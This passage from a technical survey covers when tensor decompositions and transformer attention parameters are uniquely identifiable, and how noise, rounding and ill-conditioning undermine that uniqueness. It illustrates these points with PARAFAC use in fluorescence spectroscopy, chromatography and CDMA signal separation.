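We can recover M₁ from the coefficient of ε² in the output. We can then compute the first layer's effect on the mean exactly, including all the smaller terms, and subtract it. The leading remaining term is of order ε⁶ and depends on M₂ but on no later layer. Repeating this recovers the whole stack, but the method is extremely sensitive to noise because the later layers' effects are tiny.

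The condition on skew-symmetric matrices ensures that some spread survives. If M₁ is skew-symmetric, zᵀM₁z is zero for every z, and two input tokens m + z and m − z both become

m + tanh(mᵀM₁z)z.

The common value depends on M₁, so M₁ remains identifiable. But every later layer receives two identical tokens, so all later score matrices can take any value without changing the output. The same is true of the layers after one whose score matrix is zero.

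With three or more tokens that do not lie on a line, a nonzero skew-symmetric matrix can preserve some spread. For two softmax layers and at least three tokens, Konda shows that the function determines both score matrices whenever L and M₁ are nonzero. It remains open whether the function also determines the score matrices in deeper stacks that combine skew-symmetric score matrices with others.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers networks whose function respects a symmetry, for example because rotating an input image rotates the output. It shows that if the function determines the weights up to changes of basis between layers, each layer must also respect the symmetry, for a suitable transformation of its activations. Testing the network's behaviour for the symmetry could then support a conclusion about its layers.

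Konda's theorem does not cover an ordinary transformer, however. It leaves out several features:

- **Several heads.** Heads can change order within each layer, and the deeper layers receive sums of many heads' outputs. The argument for a single layer can't isolate a deep layer's heads, because nobody can choose that layer's inputs freely from outside.
- **Masks.** Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself and the others average over different sets of tokens. The expansion around equal tokens would have to track each position separately.
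- **Skip connections.** These carry the differences between tokens past the attention layer, so a layer that would otherwise collapse them need not hide the later ones. They also have no weights that could absorb a change of basis, which removes the freedom to choose a new basis after every layer.

The theorem also does not cover feed-forward layers or normalisation. Henry and colleagues expect skip connections to make linear attention more identifiable, because these connections break the scaling freedom, but have not proved it. Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

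Researchers who can record a model's activations can use more than its end-to-end function. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies stacks of multi-head softmax layers. If the output of every layer is visible, then for almost all weights, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitably chosen inputs determine each layer's function on every input, where h is the largest number of heads in a layer. With 768 dimensions and 12 heads, that is 19,201 inputs of at most 65 tokens each. If only the final output is visible, the paper's general bound is just over two inputs per parameter, or about 57 million for 12 such layers. Once each layer's function is known, the single-layer theorem determines its heads. The paper also leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation, but this matters less if researchers record the input and output of each attention layer.

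### Attention weights at a single input

An older paper, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019), shows that a head's output on a given input often does not determine its attention weights, which can seem to contradict these theorems. Suppose a head's values are single numbers and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. If the head attends to them equally, its output is 2. The weights (½, 0, ½) and (¼, ½, ¼) also give 2.

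An attention head's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors. If there are more tokens than the head has dimensions, the value vectors are linearly dependent, and the weights can change without affecting the sum. For 128 tokens and a head with 64 dimensions, there are at least 64 independent ways to change the weights, or 63 if they still have to sum to one. Small enough changes keep the weights positive, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero.

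Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In the language model BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective attention equals ordinary attention for short inputs and diverges from it as inputs grow beyond 64 tokens. Ordinary attention in the middle layers peaks at the separator tokens that mark the ends of text segments, but effective attention has no such peak. Earlier researchers had suspected that attending to these tokens does nothing.

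Effective attention can contain negative weights, so it is not always a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which yields unique weights that still form a distribution.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects to the original argument on the grounds that alternative weights should count only if the head could produce them from queries and keys. If we hold the keys fixed, a query vector of 64 numbers determines the weights, and the head's output before the output matrix also has 64 numbers. For typical keys and values, a small change to the query therefore changes the output. Other queries might still give the same output, but in general they do not form a continuous family.

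Brunner and colleagues' result is compatible with the uniqueness of softmax heads because it concerns one input at a time. They note that attention weights are not model parameters. A head with a different QK matrix might give the same output on one sentence, but not on every input unless its OV matrix were zero. The QK matrix then determines the attention weights for each sentence. A researcher can therefore state as fact that a head attended to a separator token, but needs further evidence to claim that this attention influenced the output.

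## What noise and limited precision do to exact uniqueness

The uniqueness theorems assume that the analyst knows a tensor or a function exactly. In practice there is always some error, if only because computers round the numbers they store. The theorems do not rule out a second decomposition that matches the tensor or function to within this error but has quite different parts.

### How far small errors move the terms

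Let us return to the test scores, but suppose that verbal ability counts only 1% more in the oral part than in the written part, instead of double. The columns of C are now (1, 1.01) and (1, 1). They are not parallel, so Kruskal's condition still holds and the decomposition is unique. Now store the scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. It rounds numbers between 2 and 4 to the nearest 1/64 and numbers between 4 and 8 to the nearest 1/32. The written scores stay the same, and the oral scores change by less than 0.3%:

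```
written:       oral, exact:        oral, rounded:
| 3  4 |       | 3.01  4.02 |      | 3.015625  4.03125 |
| 4  7 |       | 4.03  7.06 |      | 4.03125   7.0625  |
```

Simultaneous diagonalisation, carried out without any further rounding, gives these factors:

```
                         exact scores    rounded scores
verbal ability             (1, 3)           (1, 2)
verbal demand              (1, 2)           (1, 2)
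quantitative ability       (2, 1)           (2, 1)
quantitative demand        (1, 1)           (2, 1)
```

The rounded scores also have a unique decomposition, but it differs from the original. The two tests required equal quantitative skill before rounding, and now the first requires twice as much as the second.

To see why the terms move so easily, we can mix them as if their third-mode vectors were parallel. For every number t, the mixture

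(a₁ + t·a₂)⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗(b₂ − t·b₁)⊗c₂

differs from the original tensor by t·a₂⊗b₁⊗(c₁ − c₂). Since c₁ and c₂ differ by only 1%, a large change in the terms produces an error about a hundredth as large. The same is true for two hidden units of a bilinear layer that write in nearly the same output direction.

The condition number of a decomposition is the largest factor by which a very small error in the tensor can grow in the parts. *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) computes it from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the tensor's entries with respect to the entries of the factors. If the Jacobian has a small singular value, the factors can move in some direction while the tensor barely changes. The condition number is the inverse of the smallest singular value, leaving out the zeros that come from rescaling. *The condition number of join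 decompositions* (Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) defines a version that measures how far the terms move, rather than how far the factor vectors move.

By the second definition, the condition number is about 33 for the original test scores, where verbal ability counts double in the oral part, and about 2,100 when verbal ability counts only 1% more. In the rounding example, the combined movement of the two terms was about 260 times as large as the rounding error. Rounding errors in some other directions could have moved the terms considerably more.

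A close fit therefore does not show that the terms are accurate. Vannieuwenhoven notes that analysts often stop once the fit is good, although many fitting programs already compute the Jacobian and could report the condition number with little extra computation. But the condition number measures only how much small errors can change the decomposition that the program found. A low value does not prove uniqueness, because some tensors have several decompositions that are each insensitive to small errors.

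For random tensors, the average condition number is usually infinite, as *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019) proves. But a few extreme cases can make an average infinite even when most values are moderate. For example, if δ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/δ is infinite, yet 1/δ is below 10 in nine cases out of ten. It's therefore better to compute the condition number of the decomposition at hand than to rely on the average.

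The choice of algorithm can add error. Simultaneous diagonalisation separates the terms only by their eigenvalues. With 100 terms, it has to distinguish 100 numbers on a line, and if the numbers are random, the closest two typically differ by about a ten-thousandth of the range. So two terms can be hard to separate even if their third-mode vectors are far apart. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven prove in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (2018) that every algorithm of this kind is unstable for some open set of tensors, even if each of its steps is stable. Borsoi and colleagues report that practitioners often use local optimisation instead and that it performs well.

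### When no best approximation exists

An analyst who expects R terms usually looks for the R-term tensor closest to the data. For matrices, the first R terms of the SVD always provide the best approximation. For tensors with three or more modes, there may be none. De Silva and Lim (2008), in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, explain this with the tensor

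T = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x,

where x and y are not parallel. T has rank 3. But for every n we can write down a tensor with only two terms:

Tₙ = n(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n) − n·x⊗x⊗x.

If we multiply out the first term, we get n·x⊗x⊗x, which the second term cancels, followed by T and a remainder of size about 1/n. We can therefore make the error as small as we like but never zero. For x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), the numbers are:

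| n | Size of each term | Error relative to T | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 2,800 |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.8 billion |

Each Tₙ satisfies Kruskal's condition, so its two terms are unique. But as n increases, the terms grow without limit and point in nearly opposite directions, so their size depends on when the fitting program stops. Making the fit ten times better makes the terms a thousand times more sensitive to error.

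The same thing can happen in a neural network. Suppose a network with two squared hidden units has to learn the outputs y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁². The tensor of this function is T, so the network can approximate the function arbitrarily well only if its weights grow without bound. Three squared units can compute the function exactly, and so can a bilinear layer with two units, one for x₁x₂ and one for x₁².

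De Silva and Lim prove that at least two terms must diverge whenever tensors with R terms approach a tensor of higher rank. Changing the measure of error does not prevent this. These failures are not rare, because the three-mode tensors without a best two-term approximation fill a set of positive volume. No 2×2×2 tensor of rank 3 has a best two-term approximation, and this includes the earlier example whose slices are the identity matrix and a quarter-turn rotation. Noise can turn a tensor with R terms into one with no best R-term approximation.

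One remedy is to bound the size of the terms. A best approximation then exists, but its terms may depend on the bound. De Silva and Lim suggest accepting the limiting tensor itself as a solution, which in the example means using T instead of any Tₙ. But T, like every 2×2×2 tensor of rank 3, has more than one decomposition into three terms. A best Tucker approximation always exists for any chosen core size, but its factors are not unique. Chemists who fit CP models treat large terms that nearly cancel as a warning sign.

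### A robust version of Kruskal's theorem

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, prove a version of Kruskal's theorem that can rule out a very different decomposition that fits almost as well, which the condition number cannot do. They replace the k-rank with a robust k-rank, the largest k for which every set of k columns is clearly independent, meaning that its smallest singular value is at least 1/τ for some chosen τ. The columns (1, 1.01) and (1, 1) have an ordinary k-rank of 2, but their smallest singular value is only about 0.005, so their robust k-rank is 2 only if τ is at least about 200.

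Suppose that the robust k-ranks of a three-mode tensor with R terms sum to at least 2R + 2. If another decomposition with at most R terms comes within ε of the tensor, then each of its factor matrices is within ε′ of the original, up to order and scale, where

ε = ε′ / (R⁶ × a polynomial in τ, the column lengths and the tensor's dimensions).

The columns of both decompositions must have bounded length, which excludes diverging pairs like those in Tₙ. The rival needs no condition on its k-ranks, because the proof shows that a bounded rival that fits closely must also have well-separated columns.

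The bound improves on what the usual proofs would give. Kruskal's original argument uses induction, and each step would multiply the error by about τ times the dimension, so after dozens of steps the data would need exponential accuracy. Bhaskara and colleagues use a different induction that does not accumulate error in this way. They are interested in statistical models, where a tensor estimated from samples becomes more accurate as the number of samples grows, so a polynomial bound means that a polynomial number of samples is enough.

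For a particular network, however, the bound is too strict to be much use. With R = 100 terms, R⁶ is 10¹², so guaranteeing factors accurate to 0.01 would require a fit error below 10⁻¹⁴, even ignoring the other polynomial. The version for more modes is stricter still. For four modes, as in the tensor of a linear attention head, it raises ε′/R to the 16th power, which gives 10⁻⁶⁴ for the same numbers. These conditions are sufficient, and real decompositions may tolerate far more error, but the theorem doesn't show how much more.

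Finding a decomposition also takes a lot of computation. Bhaskara and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an R-term approximation whose error is at most five times that of the best available one, but its running time grows exponentially in R². If the tensor also satisfies the robust condition and the error is small enough, the theorem guarantees that the algorithm's terms are approximately correct.

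### Weak signals in deep attention

Similar problems occur when researchers try to infer attention weights from a network's outputs. Konda's uniqueness theorem for softmax stacks relies on effects that become very weak in the later layers. One way to measure this weakness is to find the lowest degree at which a derivative of the output at zero input depends on the last score matrix. That degree is 3 with one layer, 7 with two, 19 with three and 55 with four.

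Konda also studies what happens when all query and key weights shrink in proportion to a small number t, while the value matrices stay fixed. The singular values of the Jacobian show how strongly small changes to the weights affect the outputs on a fixed set of inputs. For three layers of width 4 with query and key vectors of length 2, the 96 directions in weight space divide as follows:

| What changes | Number of directions | Strength of the effect |
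|---|---|---|
| Combined value matrix | 16 | does not shrink with t |
| Score matrix of layer 1 | 12 | t |
| Score matrix of layer 2 | 12 | t⁵ |
| Score matrix of layer 3 | 12 | t¹⁷ |
| Gauge freedom only | 44 | exactly zero |

The powers arise because attention brings tokens closer together. The score matrices are of order t², since each is a product of query and key weights. After the first layer, the differences between tokens are of order t². The second layer's effect on the mean involves the square of these differences, t⁴, and the derivative with respect to a query or key weight adds another factor of t, giving t⁵. After the second layer, the differences are of order t⁸, so the same calculation gives t¹⁷ for the third. Halving t therefore weakens the effect of the third layer's scores by a factor of about 131,000.

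Konda checked these rates on 48 input sequences using 120-digit arithmetic. At t = 0.06, the smallest nonzero singular value was about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁸. A standard calculation in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, counted only singular values larger than 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest and found a rank of 40 instead of the true 52. The 12 missing directions are those of the third layer. A researcher who relied on this count would mistake them for gauge freedom and conclude that the third layer's scores have no effect on the function. The cutoff caused the wrong count, since it also gives 40 at high precision. However, a lower cutoff would not have helped in double precision, which cannot resolve such small values.

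This matters for the Jacobian test that Usevich and colleagues use for polynomial networks. A full numerical rank is good evidence that small changes to the weights change the function, but a low numerical rank may only show that some of those changes have a weak effect, not that they have none. To avoid this confusion, Konda derives the 44 gauge directions algebraically and separates them out before computing the other singular values.

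A second experiment tests how well an observer can recover a single weight from a noisy output. It uses a two-layer network whose tokens are single numbers, and every weight is known except the final query and key weight, which share the value 0.1. The second layer's scores change the mean output by only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, too little to show up in ordinary single-precision numbers. Over 400 trials at each noise level, the typical error in the recovered weight was:

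| Noise relative to the layer's effect | Error relative to the true weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.54 |
| 1,000% | 1.31 |

The estimates had to lie between 0 and 0.3, so an error of 1.31 is little better than guessing. In exact arithmetic, the same output determines the weight uniquely.

These figures come from networks with scores close to zero and from inputs that Konda chose. Trained heads that focus sharply on a few tokens have large scores, so the rates do not apply to them directly. The model also leaves out skip connections, which can stop tokens from becoming alike. Konda leaves for future study how common such weak effects are in trained networks.

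### Recovering heads from rounded outputs

In a layer with several heads, an observer of the layer's output also has to split a sum into its parts. The repeated-token method of Kim and Kim does this perfectly when the outputs are exact. In the earlier example with two heads, rounding the four measurements first has a large effect:

```
                  R(1)     R(2)     R(3)     R(4)      r₁       r₂
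exact             5/4      14/15    3/4      22/35     1        3
three decimals    1.250    0.933    0.750    0.629     1.12     3.38
two decimals      1.25     0.93     0.75     0.63     −0.14     2.47
```

With two decimals, the result is not even possible, because r₁ is an exponential and must be positive.

Kim and Kim prove that if every output is accurate to within a small enough τ, the heads' recovered parameters are accurate to within Cτ. The constant C depends on the model and the chosen inputs. It grows when two heads have similar scores or when a head contributes little to the output.

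No single constant bounds the ratio of estimation error to output error for all models, whichever method the observer uses. Suppose that tokens are single numbers between −1 and 1, so each head has one QK number and one value number. The first model has two heads with QK numbers 0 and 0.000001 and values 1 and −1. Changing a head's QK number by δ changes its weighted average of the tokens by at most δ, so the combined output stays within 10⁻⁶ of zero. The second model has the same values but QK numbers 1 and 1.000001, and its output is just as small. If the outputs are accurate only to 10⁻⁶, an observer may see zero for every input to either model. Any estimate of the QK numbers is then wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the models, which is 500,000 times the output error. Moving the heads in each pair closer together makes this ratio as large as we like.

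Each head in these pairs can have a large output on its own. Removing only one head may therefore change the result substantially, even though the two together do almost nothing.

For layers with random weights, Kim and Kim measured how much the algorithm magnifies small output errors. The median factor was 7 × 10⁶ for two heads and tokens of width 3, and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for four heads and tokens of width 4. Since double precision rounds numbers at about the 16th digit, a factor of 10¹⁵ leaves almost no accuracy.

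They also ran the algorithm on 100 random models of each size, rounding the outputs to either 180 digits or double precision. All later calculations used 180 digits in both cases. The table shows how many runs recovered every head with an error below 0.01:

| Token width | Heads | 180 digits | Double precision | Double precision with extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
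| 3 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The extra inputs are single tokens. The standard algorithm calculates their outputs from its own estimates, so errors in those estimates spread. Measuring the outputs directly prevents this and raises the success rate for four heads of width 3 from 1% to 31%.

These failures may be specific to the algorithm, unlike those in the construction with two nearly cancelling heads. Each of the algorithm's polynomial fits uses only as many measurements as it has unknown coefficients, and a method that fitted many more inputs at once might average out some of the rounding errors. Researchers who can look inside the model can record each head's output separately, so they can skip the hardest step, which is splitting the sum of the heads' outputs.

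## What chemists and signal engineers learned from unique decompositions

Chemists have fitted CP decompositions to noisy measurements since the early 1980s. Unlike researchers who study neural networks, they can mix known compounds and check whether the fitted terms match them. These experiments work well when the physics guarantees that the signal is a sum of rank-one terms. With natural samples, chemists can be unsure what the terms represent even when the decomposition passes the usual checks.

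### Fluorescence spectroscopy

Fluorescent compounds absorb light and then emit light, usually at longer wavelengths. To measure a sample, a chemist excites it at one wavelength after another and each time records the emitted light at many wavelengths. Each sample's readings form a matrix, and the matrices for several samples form a three-mode tensor.

Rinnan (2004), in *Application of PARAFAC on Spectral Data*, describes what happens inside a molecule. Light lifts an electron to an excited state, and the electron drops to the lowest level of that state before the molecule emits anything. The excitation wavelength therefore affects how many molecules emit light, but not the shape of the spectrum they emit. In a dilute solution the signal is also proportional to the concentration. One compound's signal in sample i, at emission wavelength j and excitation wavelength k, is then

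(concentration)ᵢ × (emission)ⱼ × (absorption)ₖ,

which is a rank-one term. The signals of different compounds add up, so the tensor has one term per compound.

The decomposition is unique under mild conditions. Two samples are enough in exact arithmetic if the compounds' emission spectra are linearly independent, their absorption spectra are too, and no two compounds' concentrations change by the same factor from one sample to the other.

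A 1997 tutorial by Rasmus Bro introduced the standard test data. According to R Documentation's *Amino acids fluorescence data*, the five samples contain different amounts of tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine in buffered water. With 201 emission and 61 excitation wavelengths, the tensor has 61,305 entries, but three rank-one terms have only 795 free numbers, so a wrong model would be unlikely to fit well by accident. Eigenvector's *PARAFAC (PARAllel FACtor analysis) for multi-way arrays*, part of a chemometrics program's documentation, describes a larger test with 27 mixtures of four compounds, where a four-term fit returned one term for each compound.

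Chemists have since tried the three amino acids in a harder setting, with samples of cell culture medium and human plasma. They calibrated the method on seven mixtures of the pure amino acids, then decomposed all 26 samples together into six terms. Three terms closely matched the spectra of the pure amino acids. The other three came from unidentified substances, one in the medium and two in the plasma, whose spectra overlapped with those of the amino acids. The estimates for the culture medium were close to its known composition:

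| Amino acid | Known (μg/mL) | Estimated (μg/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenylalanine | 15.00 | 14.37 |
| Tyrosine | 20.00 | 21.27 |
| Tryptophan | 5.00 | 4.96 |

When the chemists added known amounts of the amino acids to the samples, they recovered between 89% and 120% of each amount. The largest errors for tyrosine and tryptophan occurred at the lowest concentrations. None of the calibration mixtures contained the unidentified substances. Chemists call this ability to measure a compound despite unknown contaminants the second-order advantage. It depends on the terms being unique.

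### What two modes leave open

Suppose that a chemist measures emission at only one excitation wavelength. The data are then a matrix of samples by wavelengths, and chemists call the task of splitting it into compounds curve resolution. Concentrations and light intensities can't be negative, which rules out many ways of mixing the factors but usually not all. Here is an example with two samples, two compounds and three wavelengths:

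```
              concentrations    spectrum
compound 1    c₁ = (1, 2)       s₁ = (1, 4, 2)
compound 2    c₂ = (2, 1)       s₂ = (1, 2, 4)

sample 1:     s₁ + 2s₂ = (3, 8, 10)
sample 2:    2s₁ +  s₂ = (3, 10, 8)
```

For every number t, the same data also equal

c₁(s₁ − t·s₂)ᵀ + (c₂ + t·c₁)s₂ᵀ,

and no entry of the factors is negative as long as t lies between −½ and ½:

| t | Spectrum of compound 1 | Concentrations of compound 2 | Compound 1's share of the signal |
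|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | (1.5, 5, 4) | (1.5, 0) | 75% |
| 0 | (1, 4, 2) | (2, 1) | 50% |
| ½ | (0.5, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2) | 25% |

If the spectrum of compound 2 may change as well, compound 1's share can be anything from 10% to 90%.

Careful analysts report this range instead of a single solution. They commonly look for the permitted solutions in which a compound contributes most and least to the total signal, then plot the two profiles as the edges of a band. When a mixture has only a few compounds, chemists can also map every permitted profile, and they call the result the area of feasible solutions.

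Certain zeros in the data shrink the range. In the example, t can't be positive if compound 2 emits at some wavelength where compound 1 does not. It can't be negative if some sample contains compound 1 but not compound 2. Together, these conditions fix the spectrum of compound 1, even if the spectrum of compound 2 is not determined. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies when single columns of a non-negative factorisation are unique in this way.

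A third mode can remove the range without any such zeros, but only if the analyst uses it. Rinnan flattened the readings from each of nine samples containing indole and tryptophan into one long row. Principal component analysis, which is essentially an SVD, then produced one component that resembled a compound and another with no clear chemical meaning. A CP decomposition of the unflattened tensor produced two terms that closely resembled indole and tryptophan.

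### Choosing the number of terms

An analyst who decomposes a known mixture knows how many terms to expect, but for other samples the analyst must also work out the number. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC*, explain that with too few terms, one term may combine several compounds, and with too many, several terms may share one compound, often mixed with noise.

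Bro and Kiers (2003) proposed a check called core consistency. The analyst keeps the fitted factor matrices but lets their columns combine through a Tucker core. If the CP model is right, the extra combinations should hardly improve the fit. Let G be the core that fits best and T the CP core, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For R terms, the core consistency is

100 × (1 − ‖G − T‖² / R),

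where ‖G − T‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. For example, suppose that R is 2 and G differs from T in one off-diagonal entry. If that entry is 0.5, the score is 87.5. If it is 2, the score is −100.

*Core consistency*, a page in the documentation of the Python package TLViz, gives a core consistency score of 99.8 for three terms and below zero for four on Bro's amino acid data. The fourth term has only noise left to fit, and noise does not have a rank-one form, so combining that term with the others improves the fit.

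Bro and Kiers recommend the largest model that still scores well enough, but there is no universal threshold. Eigenvector's *corcondia* treats scores well below 70–90 as a sign of too many terms or a wrong model. *Core consistency diagnostic aided by reconstruction error for accurate enumeration* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2013) reports that the best threshold rises as the data become less noisy.

The check can also reject a useful model. In the experiment with plasma and culture medium, the scores were:

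| Terms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core consistency | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 60.7 | 43.1 | 39.2 | 1.0 |

The usual rule would select three terms. The chemists chose six because they also compared the terms with reference spectra and looked at the calibration errors, and the six-term model gave the accurate concentrations. *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?* (Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan, 2023) examines the same problem in food and drinks, which contain many fluorescent compounds.

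A high score can be just as misleading. A single best-fitting term always scores 100, whatever the data, because there are no other terms for it to combine with.

The check also fails when the number of terms exceeds the length of the shortest mode, as is common in neural networks. A 6×6×6 tensor with eight terms can satisfy Kruskal's condition with equality, since 6 + 6 + 6 = 2 × 8 + 2. But eight columns of length six are linearly dependent, so many different cores fit the tensor perfectly. If a program picks the smallest of these cores, the correct factors score only about 42 on average when they are random.

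### Split halves, restarts and cancelling terms

In split-half analysis, the analyst decomposes two halves of the samples separately and compares the resulting spectra. Murphy and colleagues demonstrated it on 224 water samples from San Francisco Bay, collected in four surveys between February and October 2006. They divided the samples into four groups and combined the groups in pairs, which gave six halves and three comparisons.

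The choice of groups determines what agreement can show. When Murphy and colleagues spread each survey over all four groups, the six terms agreed closely. They then made each survey its own group, so every comparison was between two surveys and the other two. The agreement was somewhat weaker, but it was reasonably strong evidence that the main terms did not change with the seasons, which the first split could not test.

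Murphy and colleagues warn that two similar halves of the data can also give the same wrong solution. Suppose two compounds always occur in the same ratio. Their joint signal is then a block term whose matrix has rank two. If the model has only one term for both, that term roughly matches the leading singular vectors of the matrix, which blend the two spectra. The ratio is the same in every half, so every half gives the same blend.

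Most fitting programs improve an initial guess step by step and can get stuck at a poor solution. Murphy and colleagues advise repeating the fit from different random starting points and keeping the result with the smallest error. If several runs reach the same smallest error with clearly different terms, the data do not determine the terms. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a program can find the best fit every time even when the model is wrong.

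Analysts can also compare different programs. Hopke and colleagues (1998) ran four of them on data that barely separate the terms, including fluorescence measurements of an amino acid. The three that used iterative least squares agreed once they had converged, but the one that used a closed-form approximation gave a different answer.

Analysts often check for the diverging terms that de Silva and Lim describe by computing the cosine of the angle between two terms' vectors in each mode and multiplying the three cosines. A product near −1 means the terms almost cancel. For the diverging pair in the previous section, the product is −0.985 at n = 10 and approaches −1 as n grows.

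Requiring all factors to be non-negative prevents this, since terms without negative entries can't cancel. Murphy and colleagues note that such constraints often make a fit more stable but can also hide problems with the data or the model.

### When the signal is not a sum of rank-one terms

Some of the light that reaches the detector comes from Rayleigh scattering rather than fluorescence. Scattered light leaves the sample at the wavelength at which it arrived, so it forms a diagonal ridge in the matrix of excitation and emission wavelengths. A sharp ridge that crosses 50 wavelengths has rank 50, like the 50×50 identity matrix, so a few rank-one terms can't describe it. Chemists cut the ridge out or interpolate across it. R Documentation's *dorrit* notes that its version of the 27-sample data contains interpolated values in these regions. Interpolation can distort narrow peaks nearby, such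 as tryptophan's.

Samples also absorb part of the light on its way in and out. This inner filter effect is usually strongest at short wavelengths, so the shape of a compound's emission spectrum depends on the excitation wavelength, which violates the rank-one model. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey of 554 Swedish lakes in which more than 97% needed a correction for this effect at 250 nanometres. Chemists can usually calculate the correction from a separate measurement of how much light the sample absorbs.

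Interactions between compounds can be harder to notice. In quenching, another substance reduces the light a compound emits. If it dims the compound equally at all wavelengths, the compound's signal is still an exact rank-one term with the correct spectra, but the fitted concentrations are too low in every sample that contains the other substance. Core consistency, split halves and restarts can't reveal the error, because the model fits perfectly. A chemist could find it by adding a known amount of the compound to a sample and checking how much the signal rises. Other interactions, or a change in acidity, can alter the shape of a spectrum, and the compound then needs more than one term.

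Natural water presents several of these difficulties at once. It contains dissolved organic matter from many sources, and nobody knows in advance how many fluorescent compounds are present. According to Murphy and colleagues, two-thirds of the studies published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven terms, although the true number of compounds is presumably much larger. Some published terms mix protein-like signals with signals resembling those of humic substances, which form when plants decay. Models with five or more terms often have low or even negative core consistency, even when other evidence strongly suggests that they capture real chemistry.

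When the same term appears in many samples, researchers can still track how its intensity changes from place to place. But they can't convert the intensity into a concentration without knowing the compound, and Murphy and colleagues say that the chemical interpretation is not completely clear. Among the 238 papers from 2011 and 2012 that used CP to interpret data, more than 70% concerned fluorescence, and more than 70% of those concerned natural organic matter. So about half of the papers were in an area where the identity of the terms was uncertain.

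### PARAFAC2 and shifting peaks

In chromatography, compounds travel through a column at different speeds, and a detector records a spectrum at each moment as they leave. Samples, times and wavelengths again form a three-mode tensor. But the CP form requires a compound to have the same time profile in every sample, and a compound may leave the column slightly later in one run than in the next.

PARAFAC2 gives every sample its own time profiles. If X_k holds the readings for sample k, with a row for each time and a column for each wavelength, then

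X_k = B_k diag(c_k) Aᵀ.

The columns of A are the spectra, c_k contains the concentrations, and the columns of B_k are the time profiles in sample k. If the time profiles could be anything, the data would not determine the spectra. PARAFAC2 therefore requires B_kᵀB_k to be the same matrix H for all samples, which means that the lengths of the profiles and the dot products between them can't change. Here is what this permits for two overlapping peaks:

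```
                       peak 1             peak 2             dot product
first sample           (1, 2, 1, 0, 0)    (0, 1, 2, 1, 0)         4
both peaks later       (0, 1, 2, 1, 0)    (0, 0, 1, 2, 1)         4
only peak 2 later      (1, 2, 1, 0, 0)    (0, 0, 1, 2, 1)         1
```

The model can therefore describe a run in which everything arrives late, but not one in which only one of two overlapping compounds does.

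The additional freedom also means that the analyst needs more samples. The time profiles drop out of the product

X_kᵀX_k = A diag(c_k) H diag(c_k) Aᵀ,

so the spectra and concentrations have to come from these matrices. With two compounds and two wavelengths, each matrix is symmetric and supplies three numbers, so two samples supply six. After we remove the freedom to rescale, A, H and the concentrations contain seven unknowns, so infinitely many solutions remain. The CP model needs only two samples in the same situation.

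Choosing the number of terms is also difficult in PARAFAC2. Kamstrup-Nielsen, Johnsen and Bro, in *Core consistency diagnostic in PARAFAC2*, note that the usual algorithm fits an ordinary CP model as one of its steps, so core consistency can be computed at that step. They tested this on three measured data sets and on simulations. *PARAFAC2-based Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations with Constraints* (2024) extends PARAFAC2 to data sets that share a mode, with constraints on the factors.

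### Separating mobile phone users

Some communication systems produce a CP decomposition by design. In code-division multiple access (CDMA), which third-generation mobile networks used, several phones transmit at the same time on the same frequency. Each phone multiplies every data symbol it sends by its own short code. In 2000, Nicholas Sidiropoulos, Georgios Giannakis and Rasmus Bro pointed out that a receiver with several antennas then records a sum of rank-one terms, with one term per user:

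Σ_r (gain of user r at antenna i) × (entry j of user r's code) × (symbol k of user r).

With one antenna, the data form a matrix of code entries by symbols, and its factorization can mix the users' signals. Several antennas add a third mode. With four antennas, codes of length six and at least eight symbols, Kruskal's condition holds for eight users if the factors have the largest possible k-ranks, since 4 + 6 + 8 = 2 × 8 + 2. The receiver can then separate more users than there are antennas or entries in each code.

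The receiver does not need to know the codes or the positions of the antennas. In simulations, Sidiropoulos and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as a standard receiver that had this information. They also extended Kruskal's theorem to complex numbers, because radio engineers use them to represent signals.

The remaining freedom does little harm here either. If each symbol is +1 or −1, the receiver might reverse all the signs of one user's message, but one known symbol at the start corrects this. The symbols also provide an independent check, because the decomposition does not require them to be +1 or −1. If the recovered values cluster around two opposite numbers, the receiver has probably separated the users correctly. The model can still fail, for example if a phone moves so fast that its gains change during the recording.

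Engineers still use this approach for new hardware. *TenSIM* (2026) writes the signals of antennas with stacked programmable surfaces in tensor form so the receiver can estimate how the radio waves travel.

### Brain rhythms

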